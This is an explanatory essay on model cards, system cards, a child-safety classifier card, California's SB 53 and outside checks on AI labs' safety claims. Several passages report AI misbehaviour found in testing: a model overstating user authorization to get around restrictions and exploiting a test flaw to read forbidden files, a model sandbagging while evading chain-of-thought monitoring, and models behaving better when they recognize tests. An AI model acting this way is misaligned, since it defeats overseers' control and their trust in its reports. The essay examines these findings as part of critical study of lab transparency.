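Chae and colleagues doubt that any card can control how people use a model they have downloaded. They propose combining a "safety card" with a standard use policy and a license that makes the policy binding. On the safety card, developers would name the other models that had influenced theirs, for instance by generating its training data. They would also describe its safety training and report its safety test results. The license matters because 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. These allow almost any use, so a use policy published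 alongside one may have no legal force.

Chae and colleagues themselves raise many of the objections to this plan. US courts have been skeptical of terms that sit behind a link and that the user never accepted. Developers of downloadable models usually can't see who is breaking the rules. A model's weights (the settings it learned in training) may not qualify for copyright, which would weaken the old licenses and also the new one, if it relied on copyright. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* adds that licenses drift from restrictive to permissive as people adapt models, at times in conflict with the terms of the original. The safety card is the more promising half of the plan because readers can use the information whether or not a court would enforce the license, though somebody would still have to make developers fill it in.

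### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

Platforms use classifiers to find images of child sexual abuse that nobody has identified before. François and colleagues complained in April 2026 that these classifiers came with almost no standard documentation. Fewer than five were commercially available, so vendors felt little pressure to publish anything, and none wanted to be the first to reveal imperfect results without competitors' figures for comparison. Another worry was that publishing a classifier's weaknesses would help people evade it. François and colleagues replied that secrecy is a poor defense on its own, and that platforms should combine several safeguards so that no single failure is decisive.

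On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier of this kind. It was the first such card, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, an organization that makes free safety software. OpenAI had trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of such images in the United States.

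OpenAI reported the results separately by estimated age, race and sex, as the 2019 paper had asked. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), which Mitchell wrote with four co-authors, discusses these results. The classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

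Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's disclosure advances child safety. They credit the company with making the disparity visible and say it should now investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They add that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the figures don't show whether skin tone is the cause. Their praise is persuasive, because a platform that knows about the gap can send more images to human reviewers. Some of them are connected to the product, though. François, a co-author, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into its software at launch.

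OpenAI also disclosed that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that nobody has yet tested it on video. It explained why the share of flagged images that show abuse can be very different on a live platform than in testing. For example, a hypothetical classifier might catch 90% of abuse images and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. About 1% of its flags would be wrong on a test set where half the images show abuse, but about 99% would be wrong on a platform where one image in 10,000 does. A safety team that saw only the test result would hire far too few reviewers.

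Other developers have not published cards, so it is impossible to say whether the gap between groups is smaller or larger in their classifiers than in OpenAI's. Rodriguez and colleagues think similar biases are likely, since researchers have found them for years in other systems that filter text and images. Fear of criticism and even of legal liability discourages companies from publishing, and a vendor that publishes nothing avoids headlines about figures like 61.3%.

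More cards would help, but they would not be enough to compare classifiers fairly. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, may perform quite differently, and each company could report results on a different test set. Outsiders can't rerun the tests, because possessing the images is a crime in most places. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body keep a verified set of images on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and get back error rates for each group in a standard format, without handling the images. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent testing in its card, and ROOST has begun researching the accuracy of existing tools.

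## From model cards to the system cards of frontier labs

OpenAI's card for its child-safety classifier follows the 2019 plan closely: it covers one model and one task, and reports error rates for each group. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also publish much longer documents whose main purpose is to explain why a model is safe enough to release. How these documents developed from earlier ones is fairly well recorded up to 2023 and less so afterwards.

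### How the name changed

OpenAI published a model card for its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and another for GPT-3 in 2020. It began both cards by crediting Mitchell and colleagues' paper as the inspiration.

Meta proposed the system card in February 2022. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) credited model cards, datasheets and a similar format called FactSheets with beginning the work on transparency. They wanted to add an overview of a whole system, showing its components, how these interact, and how they use people's data.

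Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the reasoning. A product usually combines several models with other software, and similar models can do different jobs. Meta might use one image classifier to flag harmful posts and another to recommend posts people may enjoy. Both predict what is in a picture, so a card for either classifier contains little information about the product around it. Meta's first system card covered how Instagram ranks its feed of new posts from accounts people follow.

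Meta wanted both ordinary users and experts to understand the card, and admitted that this would be difficult. Its systems changed constantly, and because the company was always testing new features, a card might not apply equally to every reader. Too much detail could also help someone attack the system.

OpenAI adopted the new name within two months. It credited both model cards and system cards in its April 2022 card for DALL-E 2, an image generator, and in its March 2023 card for GPT-4. The GPT-4 card cites the 2019 paper and Meta's announcement. But OpenAI used "system" in a narrower sense than Meta, to mean a model together with its use policies, access controls and monitoring.

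Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cited the 2019 paper in its model card for Claude 2 in July 2023. It switched to the term "system card" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Neither the introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 nor the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites the 2019 paper or Meta's proposal. It is still safe to infer from the companies' earlier cards that these newer documents descend from the 2019 paper.

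The Claude cards also show why the name "system card" is useful, because a card about the weights alone could not distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organizations get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

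Whether a document is called a model card or a system card doesn't reliably indicate what it contains. Google, where eight of the 2019 paper's nine authors worked, has kept the original name, "model card". Google DeepMind's list of model cards describes them as "simple, structured overviews" and includes one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026. Google puts more detail in separate technical reports, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares to academic papers. OpenAI uses both names, and its *Deployment safety* page lists the child-safety classifier's model card directly above a system card for GPT-6 Cyber.

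### What the newest cards contain

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to be one or two pages long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The contents list of the Fable 5.1 card, from September, goes up to page 210. The table compares that card and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, with the 2019 proposal.

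| Subject | 2019 proposal | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Main uses and users; unsuitable uses | General use for Fable, vetted users for Mythos; a separate policy lists banned uses | Broad release, with stricter limits for users under 18 |
| Training data | As much detail as for test data, or at least the distribution of groups | Broad types of source, web crawler, cleaning methods, cutoff date | One sentence on "diverse datasets" and filtering |
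| Results by group | Each relevant group, and combinations of groups | Tests for social and political bias; scores on multilingual tests | Safety scores for users under 18 |
| Dangerous capabilities | No section | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Cyberattacks and other risks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Alignment tests | No section | Automated audit, monitoring of staff use, review of training data | Obeying restrictions, deceiving users, behavior in simulated workplaces |
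| Safeguards | Mitigations, under "Ethical considerations" | Filters on dangerous requests, and attempts to break them | Resistance to manipulation; monitoring of the model's use of tools |
| Outside testers | No section, although the authors wanted audits as well | METR and others; Anthropic ran most tests itself | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan |

The clearest gain is in the tests for dangerous capabilities, which the companies tie to decisions about release. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Because it also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws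 in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company tightened its controls on both internal use and the public release.

In 2019, model cards did not need a section on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), because a model such as a smile detector cannot try to get around a restriction. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally tried to get around restrictions during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. An outside partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach.

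OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra repeat more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra was also better at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and that OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehavior. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without being caught. Neither company had to publish these results in such detail, and the cards are more credible because the results make the companies' products look worse.

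The companies also correct their cards openly. OpenAI recorded six changes to the GPT-6 Astra card in its first four weeks, including new scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 records several corrections two days after publication, including fixes to charts labelled with the wrong model's name. This is far better than Jigsaw's silent retraining of Perspective. OpenAI's progress is still hard to follow from card to card, because the company keeps changing its tests and grading, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable.

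The labs disclose much less about training data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives even the minimum that the 2019 paper asked for in the training data section, which is the distribution of groups in the data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Claude Fable 5's number of parameters, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the latest version of Anthropic's training data section and earlier ones. Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was providing more information about training data and intended uses than in its previous cards.

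Results by group have also shrunk to a small part of the document. Anthropic devotes about three pages of the Fable 5.1 card to a standard test of whether a model falls back on social stereotypes, and about two to performance in different languages. None of the first ten chapters of the GPT-6 Astra card is about bias. The reason is partly technical. A smile detector's test photos can be sorted by the age of the person shown, but requests to a general-purpose model often don't show who is asking. Language is an exception because it is visible in the request, and Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. A stereotype test is a weaker substitute for results by group, because a model can avoid stereotypes in its answers and still serve some groups badly.

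The order of the chapters reflects these priorities. OpenAI put its assessment of dangerous capabilities in chapter 10 of the GPT-6 Astra card. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, the assessment comes straight after the chapters on training data and internal use. That placement fits OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes a system card as a detailed report on the company's efforts to understand and reduce a model's risks. That is a reasonable purpose, but an engineer who wants to know whether a model suits a particular job will get less help from a system card than the 2019 authors intended model cards to give.

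### What California requires

California wrote part of this practice into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025. The act covers "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must contain:

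- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the types of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also state how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow their own published safety framework. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

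Developers can put all this in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", so the labs could comply by adding a few items to documents they already published. The section of the California law does not mention the 2019 paper, and the legislators probably took the terms from the labs' practice.

Of the nine sections proposed in 2019, only "Intended use" has a nearly complete counterpart in the law. The law requires the release date and contact details, which were part of "Model details", but not the model's architecture or license. It requires a list of the languages the model supports, but not how well the model works in each. It has no counterpart to the sections on metrics, test data, training data or caveats. The summaries of risk assessments overlap with "Quantitative analyses" and "Ethical considerations", but cover only catastrophic risks. A company that found its model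 gave worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect would not have to publish the result under these provisions.

The law does more about dishonesty. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. These rules give some legal force to the integrity that Mitchell and colleagues could only hope for, but each company can still choose its own tests.

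The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give most of their documentation to regulators, if they ask for it, and to companies that build products on the models. The main document developers must publish is a summary of the content used for training, the subject that the American labs' cards cover in the least detail.

### Who checks the developer's claims

The main objection to system cards is that the company selling the model chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results. Anthropic says it ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house. It also had Claude, its own model, review the alignment assessment, which is not an independent check.

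Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that an auditor who only checked AI companies' existing claims would achieve little. The companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Good scores on alignment tests are also hard to interpret, because training may have taught the model to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks companies and outside investigators should produce much more evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

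Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that carries out such investigations, and so has a stake in the proposal. But companies would find it hard to dismiss Cotra's observation that their own researchers read competitors' system cards for practical ideas on training and monitoring, and often find too little detail to use. If specialists at a rival lab can't reproduce a safety method from its description, outsiders have little chance of judging whether it works.

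Outsiders would struggle to test Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. It refers readers to a separate risk report from August 2026 for the reasoning, and it redacted parts of the published version.

The companies' defenders can reply that nobody could have made such criticisms if the companies had published nothing. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 explained its decision that the model did not cross a threshold for speeding up AI research. This allowed Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major system card at length, to dispute the decision. He cited an outside estimate, from METR, that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to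 three times.

Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's decision on biological weapons but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unless the company sets a limit in advance, readers can't tell how close such results are to changing the decision, and publishing one before the test would take little effort.

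Outside testers can get a problem fixed before release, while readers of a finished card cannot. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such fix. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, got access to the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request, and released the model on November 17. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might never have met the problem, but without the fix the model would have been released with one layer of protection largely missing.

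SecureBio could do this only because OpenAI gave it early access. Outside work also takes up little space in the cards. The GPT-6 Astra card's table of contents shows roughly 50 pages on alignment and monitoring, about three of which cover tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a safety evaluator.

Independent testers can't fully avoid a problem that also affects the companies' own tests. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, though the two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz suspects that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests grow more misleading as the models become more capable.
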